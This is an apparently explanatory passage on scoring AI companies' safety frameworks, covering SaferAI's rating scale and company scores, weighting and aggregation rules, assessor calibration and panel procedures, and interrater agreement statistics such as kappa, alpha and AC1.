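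The seven-level scale belongs to SaferAI, an organisation that rates how AI companies manage risk. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, used it to score real frameworks. They gave each criterion a checklist of specific elements to look for but defined the levels with adjectives:

| Score | Wording of the level | Position on the scale |
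|---|---|---|
| 0% | not mentioned at all | 0 |
| 10% | barely acknowledged | 1 |
| 25% | partially addressed | 2 |
| 50% | moderately addressed | 3 |
| 75% | well addressed | 4 |
| 90% | addressed excellently | 5 |
| 100% | fulfilled to the highest possible standard | 6 |

The levels are closer together at the ends because, according to Stelling and colleagues, telling absence from a bare mention takes more precision than making distinctions in the middle. Many scores fell on the extra level at the bottom, but only one of the 780 reached the top level of 100%, for how often Anthropic evaluates its models.

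Stelling and colleagues admit that the boundary between 25% and 50% is not always sharp. On their scale, 25% means the information is "limited" and 50% means it is "decent". One checklist covers whether the company states the maximum risk it will accept in each risk domain. If a company does this for two of four domains, both descriptions fit.

Some of SaferAI's other distinctions are easy to check. For example, a framework scores lower if the company writes that it "may" do something rather than that it "will". Google DeepMind wrote in its earlier framework that its safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe) "will be updated". In the next version, it wrote "may be updated if deemed necessary", and the score fell.

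Facts of this kind can define whole levels of a rubric. The anchors below are new, but SaferAI also scores the commitment they cover, which is to halt development when safeguards are inadequate.

| Level | What the framework contains |
|---|---|
| Absent | No statement about halting development |
| Partial | A statement that the company may halt, or that it will halt but without saying when |
| Clear | A statement that the company will halt, the test result or missing safeguard that triggers the halt, and the person or body that decides |

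Three levels are enough here because the facts clearly change at only two boundaries. An author should add a fourth level only after finding another fact to define it. A question that needs finer grades is usually better split into several simple questions whose answers are added up, as in the Transparency Index.

### SaferAI's ratings of twelve companies

Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria, which they derived from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four dimensions of equal weight. Risk identification covers how a company finds and models dangers. Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk it will accept and which measurements would trigger action. Risk treatment covers the safeguards, and risk governance covers who decides and who checks. Stelling and colleagues published the supporting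 passages, their reasoning and a suggested improvement for each of the 780 scores, which came to more than 100,000 words.

| Company | Identification | Analysis | Treatment | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 11% | 20% |
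| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 24% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 22% | 18% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 17% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |

The median overall score is 18%. Stelling and colleagues call their standard aspirational because the older industries had decades to develop their practices. They scored only what each framework commits the company to, so a company with good private practices and a short document would score poorly. They also disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third.

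One researcher did the initial scoring for identification, analysis and treatment, and another did it for governance. Two others then reviewed every score, and the team "iterated until disagreements were minimal". Stelling and colleagues report no agreement coefficient, and this procedure could not have produced a meaningful one. A coefficient requires at least two people to score the same items without seeing each other's answers, but the reviewers started from existing scores. Readers can use the published reasoning to challenge any score, but it cannot show how often a second team would have given the same one.

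Inconsistencies within the paper give some idea of how easily the scores change. In the discussion, Microsoft scores 50% and G42 25% for involving internal auditors, but in the appendix they score 75% and 50%. For five companies, the overall score is one point higher in the appendix than in the main results. On risk analysis, OpenAI leads in the main results with 28% to Meta's 27%, but Meta leads in the appendix with 30% to OpenAI's 25%. Presumably the two sets come from different rounds of review. Because the scores vary this much, differences of a point or two between companies mean very little.

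One such difference puts Meta just ahead of Google DeepMind. AI Lab Watch, another scorecard of AI companies, gives Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, and the AI Safety Index also ranks Google DeepMind higher. Stelling and colleagues say the rankings differ because they looked only at explicit commitments in the frameworks, while the other schemes also count work such as safety research and the reports that accompany new models. Meta's framework is more explicit about how it models risks and monitors models after release, while Google DeepMind's leaves more to the company's discretion.

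This is a good explanation of why Meta does so much better with SaferAI than with AI Lab Watch, but it does not make the order of the two companies in SaferAI's own table reliable.

### Weighted averages

SaferAI combines its scores in a weighted average. Stelling and colleagues chose the weights by judging how much each criterion matters. The weights multiply through the levels of the rubric. The commitment to halt development counts for 20% of its group, the group for 65% of risk analysis, and risk analysis for 25% of the total, so the commitment makes up 3.25% of the total score. Because strengths make up for weaknesses in an average, a company with no such commitment could in principle still score 96.75%.

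Weights can also change the ranking when scores are close. Meta scores a point higher than Google DeepMind when the four dimensions count equally. If risk treatment counted for 40% and the other dimensions for 20% each, Google DeepMind would lead by 21.6% to 21%. Someone who cares most about actual safeguards could easily defend those weights. Authors should fix and publish the weights before anyone starts scoring, or they may be suspected of choosing weights to favour a particular company.

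### Weakest links and alternative routes

Alaga and colleagues advise against a single overall grade, partly because it could let strengths cancel weaknesses. They say that a framework with an F on both credibility and robustness and an A on everything else would not be praiseworthy. Yet if F counts as 0 and A as 5, its average would be about 3.6, between a B and a C.

A weakest-link rule avoids this problem by using the lowest score as the overall score. It suits questions where failure on one makes success on the others worthless. A company that has excellent safeguards against misuse but cannot stop thieves from copying its model has not contained the risk, because the thieves can remove the safeguards.

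A weakest-link rule becomes useless if it covers too many questions. In SaferAI's assessment, no company scored above 0% for stating its acceptable risk fully in numbers, so applying the rule across all 65 criteria would give all 12 companies zero. Covering more questions also makes a wrongful failure more likely. If an assessor has a 5% chance of wrongly failing each item, independently of the others, the chance of at least one wrongful failure is about 19% with four essential questions and about 96% with 65. It is best to name a few essential questions in advance, require a minimum score on each, and average the rest.

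Multiplication is a compromise between the two rules, since a low score drags down the whole result without completely determining it unless the score is zero. Alaga and colleagues suggest a possible formula:

(weight 1 × effectiveness) × (weight 2 × adherence) × (weight 3 × assurance)

The weights are meant to make some categories matter more than others, but they have no such effect because the formula multiplies the scores together. Doubling the weight on effectiveness doubles every framework's result, so their order stays the same. To give effectiveness more influence, the formula would have to raise its score to a higher power, for instance by squaring it.

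When a company can reach the same goal in two ways, SaferAI takes the better score, because it would be unfair to demand both. For safeguards on released models, one route is to define the measures precisely (60% of the score) and prove that they are sufficient (40%). The other is to have a strong third party verify them. G42 scored 50% for defining its measures and 0% for proof, which gives 30% for the first route. It scored 25% for the second. Under SaferAI's rule, G42 gets the higher score, 30%. Averaging the two routes would have given 27.5%. A weakest-link rule within the first route, which counts only the lower of its two scores, would have given that route 0%.

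Using the higher of the two routes' scores makes sense only if either route would be enough by itself. An audit that only confirms that a safeguard exists would not be enough. The rule also biases the final score towards leniency, because a score that is too high on either route can become the final score.

The same bias affects SaferAI's "peer ceiling" of 51%. Stelling and colleagues calculated it by taking the best score any company achieved on each criterion and combining these scores with the usual weights. They use it to argue that companies could nearly triple the median score by copying one another's best practices. The argument is sensible, but 51% is probably somewhat too high, since the best of 12 scores is more likely than the others to include an error in the company's favour.

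### The numbers behind the levels

Averaging levels requires giving them numbers, and the choice of numbers can reverse a ranking. Suppose that company X barely acknowledges four equally important criteria, while company Y ignores three of them and addresses the fourth moderately. On SaferAI's scale, X scores 10% on every criterion and Y scores 0, 0, 0 and 50%, so Y ranks higher, with an average of 12.5% against X's 10%. If the levels are numbered from 0 to 6 instead, X ranks higher, with an average of 1.0 against Y's 0.75.

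The judgements about both companies are unchanged, but the percentages make "moderately addressed" worth five times as much as "barely acknowledged", while the simple numbering makes it worth three times as much. With four criteria, Y scores higher whenever this ratio is above four. Stelling and colleagues justify their spacing by how precisely assessors need to tell the levels apart, not by how much each level is worth.

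This happens with SaferAI's real scores too. Four equally weighted criteria cover decision-making: whether each key risk has an owner, whether managers have a risk committee, how the company decides to go ahead with a model, and how it escalates incidents. Microsoft scored 75%, 0%, 75% and 0%, averaging 37.5%. Amazon scored 25%, 10%, 75% and 25%, averaging about 34%. If the levels are numbered from 0 to 6 instead, Amazon has the higher average, 2.25 to Microsoft's 2.0. Which company has the better arrangements depends on whether two solid commitments are worth more than one solid commitment and three weak ones.

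Coarser scales reduce this problem. With yes/no questions, any numbers that put "yes" above "no" give the same order of averages. With three levels, the order depends on one choice, which is how much "partial" counts relative to "clear". STREAM counts it as half. With seven levels there are five such values to choose, and few authors could justify all five.

Products are even more sensitive to the numbers assigned to the grades. Suppose one framework gets an F for effectiveness and an A for both adherence and assurance, and another gets three Ds. If the grades from F to A count as 0 to 5, Alaga and colleagues' formula with equal weights gives the first framework 0 and the second 8. If the grades count as 1 to 6, the first gets 36 and the second 27. Alaga and colleagues do not say which numbers they intend.

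An organisation that wants a ranking should calculate it using at least two reasonable ways of assigning numbers to the levels and two sets of weights. If two companies change order between these calculations, it should report them as tied and show how many of each company's scores fall at each level.

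## Preparing the assessors and running the panel

Once an organisation has settled its questions, levels and weights, assessors score the cases. An assessor may have a stake in the result, or change a score after hearing a senior colleague's opinion. Problems like these, which have little to do with the rubric's wording, account for much of what goes wrong at this stage. The procedure below has eight steps.

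| Step | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| Select the assessors and record their ties | Scores that reflect ignorance or self-interest |
| Give all of them one evidence file | Differences that only show who read what |
| Calibrate on practice cases | Private meanings for "partial" and "clear" |
| Score independently, with a written reason for each score | Copying, and scores that nobody can check |
| Compare the scores item by item | Averages that hide a misreading |
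| Adjudicate under a rule fixed in advance | Decisions by the most senior or most stubborn member |
| Invite corrections from the assessed party | Missed documents and errors of fact |
| Publish the scores, reasons and disagreements | Readers taking a divided panel for a united one |

### Who scores, and from what

The number of assessors a panel needs depends on how reliable each one is. Assessors must know the risk domain well enough to understand its evidence, but in a small field the most knowledgeable people often have ties to the companies they would judge. Excluding everyone with such ties could leave a panel on biological misuse without anyone who has run a relevant laboratory test.

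It is better to exclude assessors with a conflict of interest from the affected cases than from the whole panel. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, has a similar rule for its grant panels, whose members do not score applications on which they have a conflict. For AI risk, assessors should not score a company that employs or funds them, or a document they helped to write, but they can still point the panel to relevant evidence. They should disclose weaker ties, including public campaigning for or against a company, in a declaration that readers can see.

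The person who compiles the evidence file should also control what is added to it. An assessor who knows of a relevant document outside the file should send it to the compiler, who then gives it to every assessor or to none. The file should exclude earlier scores, whether from last year's panel or another organisation, because seeing them leads assessors to expect a particular answer.

### Teaching a shared standard

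The best-studied way to calibrate assessors is frame-of-reference training, which teaches them a common standard for each level. Psychologists developed it for judging employees' performance. A trainer describes behaviour that deserves each score on the scale. The trainees then score a practice case, compare their scores, and learn what score experts gave it and why.

Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, found that this training makes ratings more accurate. Rosales Sánchez, Díaz-Cabrera and Hernández-Fernaud (2019), in *Does effectiveness in performance appraisal improve with rater training?*, report average effects of 0.83 standard deviations in the earlier analysis (Woehr and Huffcutt, 1994) and 0.50 in the later one. If accuracy follows a bell curve, the average trained rater is more accurate than about 80% of untrained raters with an effect of 0.83, and about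 69% with an effect of 0.50.

The smaller figure is probably the better guide, since it comes from *Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012), which covered more than four times as many studies. Roch and colleagues also found that training improves some kinds of accuracy more than others. One of the largest gains was in telling stronger performers from weaker ones on a given dimension. That is useful for a rubric panel, because misjudgements of particular cases are harder to correct afterwards than an assessor's general severity.

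Experiments of this kind measure accuracy as closeness to scores set by experts. In a risk assessment, the experts who set the reference scores may be wrong, so they should write down their reasons and let trainees challenge them.

Warning raters about common errors, such as leniency, is a less reliable method. Rosales Sánchez and colleagues report that it reduces those errors but can make ratings less accurate. Raters who try not to seem lenient may mark down cases that deserve a high score.

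Senior experts are likely to think they can skip the training. Sattler, McKnight and colleagues (2015), in *Grant Peer Review*, randomly assigned 75 professors of public health to watch an 11-minute video about the NIH's nine-point scale or no video. All then had to match four short descriptions of proposals to the right scores. Those who saw the video got 74% right, against 35% for the others, and the intraclass correlation rose from 0.61 to 0.89. The experienced reviewers had sat on 19 panels on average and said they knew the scale better than the novices, but experience made no difference to accuracy.

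Sattler and colleagues call their result a best case. They took the descriptions word for word from the scale and did not let participants look at it while answering, so they tested knowledge of the scale rather than judgement of real proposals. A panel could probably get part of the benefit by keeping the anchors on the scoring form.

Results from medical examinations, where doctors score students examining patients, are less encouraging. *Examiner training and calibration for simulated clinical examinations* (Thampy, Callanan and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 studies of examiner training. Some reported modest gains in accuracy or reliability, others found almost no change, and in several the trained examiners became harsher. Longer training did not consistently produce better results.

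The largest randomised trial in the review involved 171 examiners from 12 medical schools. The trained group watched one excellent and one borderline performance, then read and discussed an explanation of the correct scores, all in 35 minutes. Their scoring was no more accurate overall, but they scored borderline performances more accurately, and the examiners whose scores had been furthest from the rest moved closer to them.

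Practice cases should sit near the boundaries between levels. Assessors learn very little from an obvious "absent", but their scores for a study that names a defence without giving a figure for how well it works will quickly show whether they understand "partial". Assessors should score each practice case before they learn the reference score, because examiners who already knew it paid less attention to the performance. Some examiners rejected a reference score when they found the explanation unconvincing, so the person running the session needs to give convincing reasons for each score rather than rely on seniority.

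### The da Costa trial

The most striking evidence for training comes from a tool much closer to an evidence rubric, the original tool for judging the risk of bias in clinical trials from Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical research. Assessors using this tool, the predecessor of RoB 2, answer questions such as whether the researchers kept patients from knowing which treatment they received, and rate the risk for each as low, unclear or high.

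Da Costa and colleagues (2017) tested whether training would make these ratings more consistent. Their protocol, *Effect of standardized training*, describes a pilot study that randomly assigned raters to minimal training or to an intensive standardised package, which included objective instructions for judging each kind of bias. The raters then assessed a set of clinical trials, and Da Costa and colleagues measured agreement with weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Within pairs of inexperienced raters, kappa ranged from 0 to 0.38 after minimal training, depending on the question, and from 0.93 to 1 after standardised training.

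These two ranges are far apart, and an effect that large is rare in research on raters. But this was a pilot, so it does not establish that a training course can bring any panel to near-perfect agreement. It also combined teaching with detailed instructions, so we cannot tell how much the written guidance would have achieved without the teaching. Assessors who train together can also learn the same mistake, and their agreement will not reveal it.

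*Poor Reliability between Cochrane Reviewers and Blinded External Reviewers* (Armijo-Olivo, Ospina and colleagues, 2014) shows that assessors who calibrate together can agree with each other but not with another group. Six reviewers practised on ten clinical trials, discussed their ratings and met regularly afterwards to stay calibrated. They then worked in pairs to rate 109 other trials that Cochrane reviewers had already rated, without seeing the earlier ratings. Kappa for the overall rating was a respectable 0.55 within the panel, but only 0.02 between the panel's agreed ratings and Cochrane's, about what chance would produce. Cochrane's reviewers had rated 66 of the trials as being at high risk of bias, while the panel gave that rating to only 31.

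Part of the gap may come from the two groups judging different things. A trial can have several outcomes, such as pain and mobility, and in 12 of the 17 Cochrane reviews it was unclear which one the reviewers had assessed. The panel had also written its own decision rules. The two groups agreed much more when the question left less room for interpretation. On how researchers had randomised their patients, kappa was 0.71 within the panel and 0.62 between the panel and Cochrane.

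A panel can guard against this by exchanging a few cases with another team that uses the same rubric. If the members of each team agree with one another but the two teams disagree, the rubric is leaving something important to each team's own habits. The organisation should also repeat calibration before each round, since there is little evidence on how long its effects last. Personal reports on each assessor's scoring may not be worthwhile. In *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review*, Hesselberg, Fostervold and colleagues (2021) randomly gave 42 reviewers at a Norwegian foundation either individual feedback or one general report. The reviewers who received individual feedback agreed with one another no better than those who received the general report.

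### Scoring alone, with reasons

Each assessor then works through the file alone and submits every score before seeing anyone else's. For each score, the assessor writes a sentence or two of explanation and cites the passage that supports the score. If the score is "absent", the assessor says where they looked.

The reasons make the next step much quicker. Suppose one assessor scores existing defences as "clear" and another scores them as "absent". The scores alone don't show why the assessors differ. If only the first cites page 40, the second has probably missed that page. If both cite it, they disagree about what it proves.

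The coordinator should keep the original scores permanently, whatever the panel decides later, because the level of agreement between independent assessors can't be calculated without them.

### Discussion, Delphi or an average

Panels usually settle differences by discussing them until they reach consensus. This works well for errors of fact, because an assessor who found evidence the others missed can show it to them. But the panel may also adopt the view of whoever spoke first or has the highest standing.

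Suppose five assessors score an item that should be scored "absent". Four score it correctly, but the fifth, a well-known expert, mistakes an advertisement for a documented attack and scores it "clear". If "absent" counts as 0, "partial" as 0.5 and "clear" as 1, the average is 0.2 and the median is 0. If discussion exposes the mistake, all five end at 0. If two colleagues defer to the expert instead, the average rises to 0.6 and the median to 1. The other two may then defer as well, and the panel will record a unanimous wrong answer.

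On NIH grant panels, every member scores an application, but usually only three are assigned to examine it in detail, and they announce their scores to the rest. *Laughter and the Chair* (Pier, Raclaw and colleagues, 2019) describes the other members' scores as anchored to those announced. An assigned reviewer's error can therefore affect the scores of members who have not studied the application closely enough to notice it.

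Agreement after a meeting is poor evidence that a panel is right. In one experiment, four panels of experienced NIH reviewers scored the same pool of applications. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) reports an alpha of 0.08 among the reviewers, barely better than chance. Within each panel, alpha was 0.67 after discussion, but between panels it was −0.05. The panels had reached different views, so an applicant's result depended on which panel read the application. Nobody knows the correct scores for these applications, so the experiment cannot show that any particular error spread.

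Panel discussion may also change results less than its cost suggests. *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion* reports that some studies estimate it moves only 10–13% of proposals across the funding line. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* found very high agreement between reviewers' independent scores and the score they reached together for the European Union's Marie Curie research grants. For most of those proposals, averaging the independent scores would have given nearly the same result without a meeting.

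In the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, assessors exchange reasons without meeting. They score privately and explain their scores. A coordinator circulates the spread of scores and the reasons without names, and everyone scores again. The rounds continue until the scores stop changing much. Since nobody knows which reasons came from a famous expert, assessors have to judge each reason on its merits, and they can change their minds without losing face.

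Assessors can still feel pressure to conform when scores are anonymous. One who sees that four others gave "absent" may drop a correct "clear" to avoid being the exception, and people may believe a plausible mistake whether or not it is signed. The coordinator can also influence the panel considerably by choosing which reasons to pass on and how to summarise them. Asking for a reason whenever someone changes a score helps reduce conformity, and circulating the reasons unedited helps limit the coordinator's influence.

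Plain averaging takes the least work and keeps the assessors fully independent. One person's error can move the average of five scores by no more than a fifth of the scale. Errors in opposite directions tend to cancel, but an error that most of the panel shares remains in the average. Averaging also treats an oversight, such as a missed page, as a difference of opinion. For example, one "absent" and one "clear" average to "partial", even when the file plainly supports "clear" and neither assessor thinks "partial" is right.

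For an evidence rubric, combining group discussion with private scoring seems best. The panel meets or exchanges messages only to settle what the documents contain. Each assessor then rescores privately, so the judgement stays with individuals, and the organisation records the median score. If the number of assessors is even, the organisation also needs a rule for when the two middle scores differ, such as recording the lower one.

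Panels can save time by discussing only some items. *A retrospective analysis of the peer review* covers 50,727 later Marie Curie proposals, each scored out of 100 by three reviewers. In 25.3% of them, all three scores were within ten points of one another, and in 12.0% every pair of scores differed by more than ten points. A rubric panel could discuss all the widely split items. It could also discuss a small random sample of the others, because assessors who agree may have overlooked the same document.

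Assessors who change their minds should revise their scores on the individual questions, not just the total. *NIH peer review* found that only 43% of assigned reviewers who revised their overall score after discussion also revised any criterion scores. In the other cases, readers cannot tell from the criterion scores why the overall score changed.

### Corrections from the assessed party

The company or research team under assessment knows its own documents best and can often find a missed passage in minutes. It should see the draft scores and the reasons for them, and have a fixed period to point to evidence. The panel decides whether the evidence changes a score, because the correction stage can otherwise become a negotiation.

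Companies' corrections tend to raise their scores, because a company will report errors that lowered its score but has no reason to mention those in its favour. Companies' responses probably made the Transparency Index more accurate, but they were very unlikely to lower any company's score. To offset this bias, the panel can recheck a sample of its most generous scores or let independent critics comment during the same period. It should also publish each change and the reason for it, so that readers can tell which companies took part.

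### Two panels compared

Tom Reed, Tegan McCaslin and Luca Righetti ran a panel using a procedure close to the one above. Their paper, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied STREAM, the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, to model reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 AI Safety Index covered a much larger subject and took a very different approach.

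| | STREAM comparison | AI Safety Index |
|---|---|---|
| Assessors | Three researchers | Seven outside experts |
| Subject | Chemical and biological tests in three model reports | 37 indicators in six domains for nine companies |
| What each assessor scored | Every applicable criterion for each test | One letter grade per company in each assigned domain |
| Weights | None, since there was no total score | Each expert's own within a domain, equal between domains |
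| Differing scores | Consensus, or a majority vote in a few cases | Average |
| The companies' part | Comments on the results before publication | A survey before grading |

For most of the tests, two of the three researchers independently listed the details in the report that met or failed each element of a criterion, gave a judgement, and wrote a short rationale. All three then reviewed every judgement together. They sent the results to the companies' safety teams, considered any objections, and published the rationales.

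This design suits a narrow subject in which most questions can be answered from a document. A reader who doubts a score can look up the rationale and check the model report. However, for lack of time, only one analyst initially assessed Google DeepMind's report, so the group discussion of it began from a single set of scores. All three assessors had helped to write STREAM and knew what each criterion was meant to capture, so their agreement would be little evidence of whether strangers could apply the standard in the same way. Reed and colleagues acknowledge that reasonable observers might reach different judgements with the same rubric, but they give no figure for how often the two analysts agreed before meeting.

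The Index could not easily have copied this method, because its 37 indicators and nine companies make 333 items, on subjects from software security to whistleblowing law, and few people are expert in all of them. The institute therefore assigned experts to the domains they knew. Its grading scales described absolute standards, so a company could not earn a good grade just by being better than its rivals, and three of the nine failed. Leaving the weights to the experts also makes sense, because nobody has shown how much a bug bounty should count relative to an independent safety review, and fixed weights would have imposed the institute's opinion on the whole panel. The institute averaged the grades, so panel members did not need to persuade one another.

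When experts set their own weights, readers cannot tell why a company got its grade. The domain on current harms includes military use of AI. According to the institute, reviewers explicitly weighed this only for Anthropic, although OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral had also sought defence work. Experts had discretion over weights so that each could decide how much an indicator matters, but here the indicator seems to have mattered for one company and not for others. The institute concedes a tension between expert discretion and consistency.

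Partial coverage can also distort comparisons between domains, because some groups of experts may grade more severely than others. The ranking of companies within a domain is unaffected as long as the same experts grade every company, since a severe group lowers all the grades together. The Index calls existential safety the industry's weakest domain, which may well be true, but the experts assigned to it may also have been stricter than the rest.

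Publishing the spread of grades would help readers judge both problems, but the institute keeps individual grades confidential and the Index gives only averages and selected comments. An average of C could mean that everyone gave a C, or that half the panel gave an A and the other half an F. The institute does mention that reviewers diverged on governance for companies with little evidence to assess, but not by how much. Written reasons are also patchy, because reviewers did not have to justify their grades.

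The missing spread matters most where scores are close. Z.ai came fifth with 0.88 and Alibaba Cloud sixth with 0.87. If five experts graded a domain and one of them raised Alibaba Cloud from a D to a D+, that expert's grade would rise by 0.3, the domain average by 0.06 and the overall score by 0.01, which would close the gap.

Confidentiality has a reasonable purpose, since experts may grade more frankly if a company cannot trace a failing grade to them. The institute could protect them and still publish the number of graders and the highest and lowest grade for each company in each domain.

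## Measuring how far assessors agree

The highest and lowest grades show how far a panel disagreed on one case. A rubric with hundreds of items also needs a summary figure, which analysts calculate from the scores assessors gave independently, before any discussion. Ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark warn in *Updated Guidelines on Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability* that the same data can be given any label from "poor" to "almost perfect" depending on the statistic, so a researcher could look for the most flattering one. An organisation should therefore choose its statistic before anyone starts scoring.

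### Two assessors and one table

Suppose assessors A and B score the same 40 items, with these results:

| | B: absent | B: partial | B: clear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: absent | 12 | 3 | 0 | 15 |
| A: partial | 3 | 9 | 3 | 15 |
| A: clear | 0 | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Total | 15 | 14 | 11 | 40 |

Percent agreement is the number of identical scores divided by the number of items. Here it is (12 + 9 + 8) / 40, or 72.5%. This figure is easy to understand, but it includes agreement that occurs by chance. Bland's *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* describes a hypothetical observer who sorts 100 subjects into 20 "yes" and 80 "no". A careful colleague and one who answers "no" every time both agree with this observer on 80 subjects.

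Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the two assessors would match if each gave every score as often as before but without looking at the case. A and B each gave "absent" to 15 of the 40 items, so by chance they would both give it to 15/40 × 15/40, or about 14.1%, of items. The same calculation gives 13.1% for "partial" and 6.9% for "clear". Chance agreement is the total, 34.1%, and kappa is (0.725 − 0.341) / (1 − 0.341), or 0.58. This means the assessors achieved 58% of the possible agreement beyond chance. In Bland's example, kappa is 0.37 for the careful colleague and 0 for the lazy one.

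Plain kappa counts "absent" against "partial" as just as bad as "absent" against "clear". Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. Klein (2018), in *Implementing a general framework for assessing interrater agreement in Stata*, gives the general rule for the two usual sets of weights:

credit = 1 − (distance between the two scores / largest possible distance)^a

The weights are linear when a = 1 and quadratic when a = 2. On a three-level scale, a one-level difference gets a credit of 0.5 under linear weights and 0.75 under quadratic weights. The analyst applies these credits to both the observed and the chance agreement, then uses the same formula as before.

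| Weights | Credit for a one-level difference | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 72.5% | 34.1% | 0.58 |
| Linear | 0.5 | 86.3% | 57.2% | 0.68 |
| Quadratic | 0.75 | 93.1% | 68.8% | 0.78 |

All three values of kappa come from the same 40 pairs of scores, so a weighted kappa is almost useless unless the report names the weights. Sophie Vanbelle, a statistician at Maastricht University, notes that the guidelines for reporting agreement studies don't specify which weights to use.

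A rubric's rule for combining scores suggests how to weight disagreements. If "partial" counts as half of "clear" in the total, as it does in STREAM, a one-level disagreement changes the total by half a point, so linear weights fit. If a case fails when an essential question scores "absent", the difference between "absent" and "partial" decides the result. The analyst should then merge "partial" with "clear" for that question and calculate unweighted kappa on pass or fail.

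### Larger panels and missing scores

Fleiss' kappa is the usual choice for three or more assessors. It measures observed agreement on each item as the share of assessor pairs who gave the same score. If three assessors score an item "absent", "absent" and "partial", one of the three pairs agrees, so observed agreement on that item is one third. The analyst averages this figure over all items. To estimate chance agreement, the analyst squares the share of all scores that fell at each level and adds the squares. The analyst then puts observed and chance agreement into the same formula as for Cohen's kappa.

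Klein notes that Fleiss' kappa extends Scott's pi, an older coefficient, and not Cohen's kappa, despite the shared name. It calculates chance agreement from how often the panel as a whole uses each level, whereas Cohen's kappa uses each assessor's own frequencies. If one assessor gives "clear" far more often than another, Cohen's formula lowers chance agreement, but Fleiss' does not. With two assessors, Fleiss' kappa can therefore never be higher than Cohen's. On the 40 items both come to 0.58, because A used each level almost as often as B did.

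Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means no disagreement, and 0 means as much disagreement as chance would produce. Alpha can weight disagreements, as weighted kappa does, so it suits ordered levels as well as plain categories. It also includes a small correction for samples with few scores. On the 40 items, alpha is 0.59 without weights and 0.78 with quadratic weights.

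The main practical advantage of alpha is that it can use any item with at least two scores, whereas the standard Fleiss method drops every item that anyone skipped. *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data* (Zapf, Castell and colleagues, 2016) compared the two in simulations. They gave almost the same values with complete data, but when half the scores were deleted at random, Fleiss' kappa was 24 to 26% too low, while alpha was off by less than 1%. With five assessors and half the scores missing, only about three items in 100 still have all five scores and can be used to calculate Fleiss' kappa.

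Assessors on a real panel, however, skip the items they find hard or know little about, which are probably the ones they would have disagreed on. Klein knew of no study that had tested this way of handling missing scores when they are not missing at random. A panel should therefore report how many scores are missing for each question, whichever statistic it uses.

### When almost every score is the same

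Suppose two assessors score 100 items and both give "absent" to 90 of them. On the other ten, one gives "absent" and the other "partial", with each assessor giving "partial" to five. They agree on 90% of items. But each gives "absent" to 95 items, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%. Their agreement is slightly below chance, and kappa is about −0.05.

Many researchers find it absurd that a coefficient can be so low when raters almost always agree, and this led the statistician Kilem Gwet to propose another coefficient, AC1. *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (Gwet, 2008) gives the example of two raters who classify 125 people as having or lacking a trait. They agree that 118 have it and disagree about the other seven. Agreement is 94.4%, yet Scott's pi is −0.03. Gwet argues that such coefficients overestimate how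 often raters agree by chance. In his view, chance agreement occurs only when at least one rater is guessing, and raters guess on only some items. He takes nearly identical scores across items as a sign that the raters rarely guessed.

AC1 uses the same formula as kappa but a different term for chance agreement. With two levels, this term is 2 × p × (1 − p), where p is the share of scores at one level, averaged over the two assessors. For the 100 items, chance agreement is 2 × 0.95 × 0.05, or 0.095, so AC1 is (0.90 − 0.095) / (1 − 0.095), or about 0.89. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* notes that AC1's chance term can never exceed 0.5, whereas kappa's can come close to 1. For the earlier table of 40 items, where no level dominates, AC1 is 0.59, almost the same as kappa.

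A simple model in Bland's textbook supports Gwet's complaint. If two assessors each judge 95% of cases correctly, whether or not the harm is present, they will agree on 90.5% of cases however common the harm is. Yet with the assessors' accuracy unchanged, kappa falls from 0.81 when half the cases truly involve the harm to 0.45 when 5% do and 0.14 when 1% do.

*Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa* (Vach and Gerke, 2023) shows that AC1's estimate of chance agreement, 2 × p × (1 − p), is actually how often two independent raters who each say "yes" with probability p would *disagree*. For a given level of agreement, AC1 therefore rises as scores become more lopsided, even though high agreement is then easier to reach by luck. In the paper's example, two raters each say "yes" to 90% of cases and agree on 80%, which is the lowest agreement possible at those rates because their "no"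 answers never coincide. Kappa is −0.11, but AC1 is 0.76.

The same is true of the 100 items above, and even of Gwet's own example. In both, the assessors never agreed on the rarer score, so their agreement was as low as it could be given how often each used that score. A coefficient of 0.89 is hard to accept for that result.

Kappa's fall in Bland's model is also more reasonable than it looks. When only 1% of cases involve the harm, an assessor who is right 95% of the time will be correct in only about 16% of their positive scores. This problem is reflected in the kappa of 0.14, but not in the agreement of 90.5% or the AC1 of 0.89.

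Gwet does have a point about what a low kappa can prove. It may mean that assessors can't recognise the rare level, or that they had almost no chance to show whether they can. De Vet, Mokkink and colleagues (2013), in *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ*, suggest a way to see past both coefficients, which is to report agreement separately for each answer:

agreement on a level = 2 × items that both assessors put at that level / (items A put there + items B put there)
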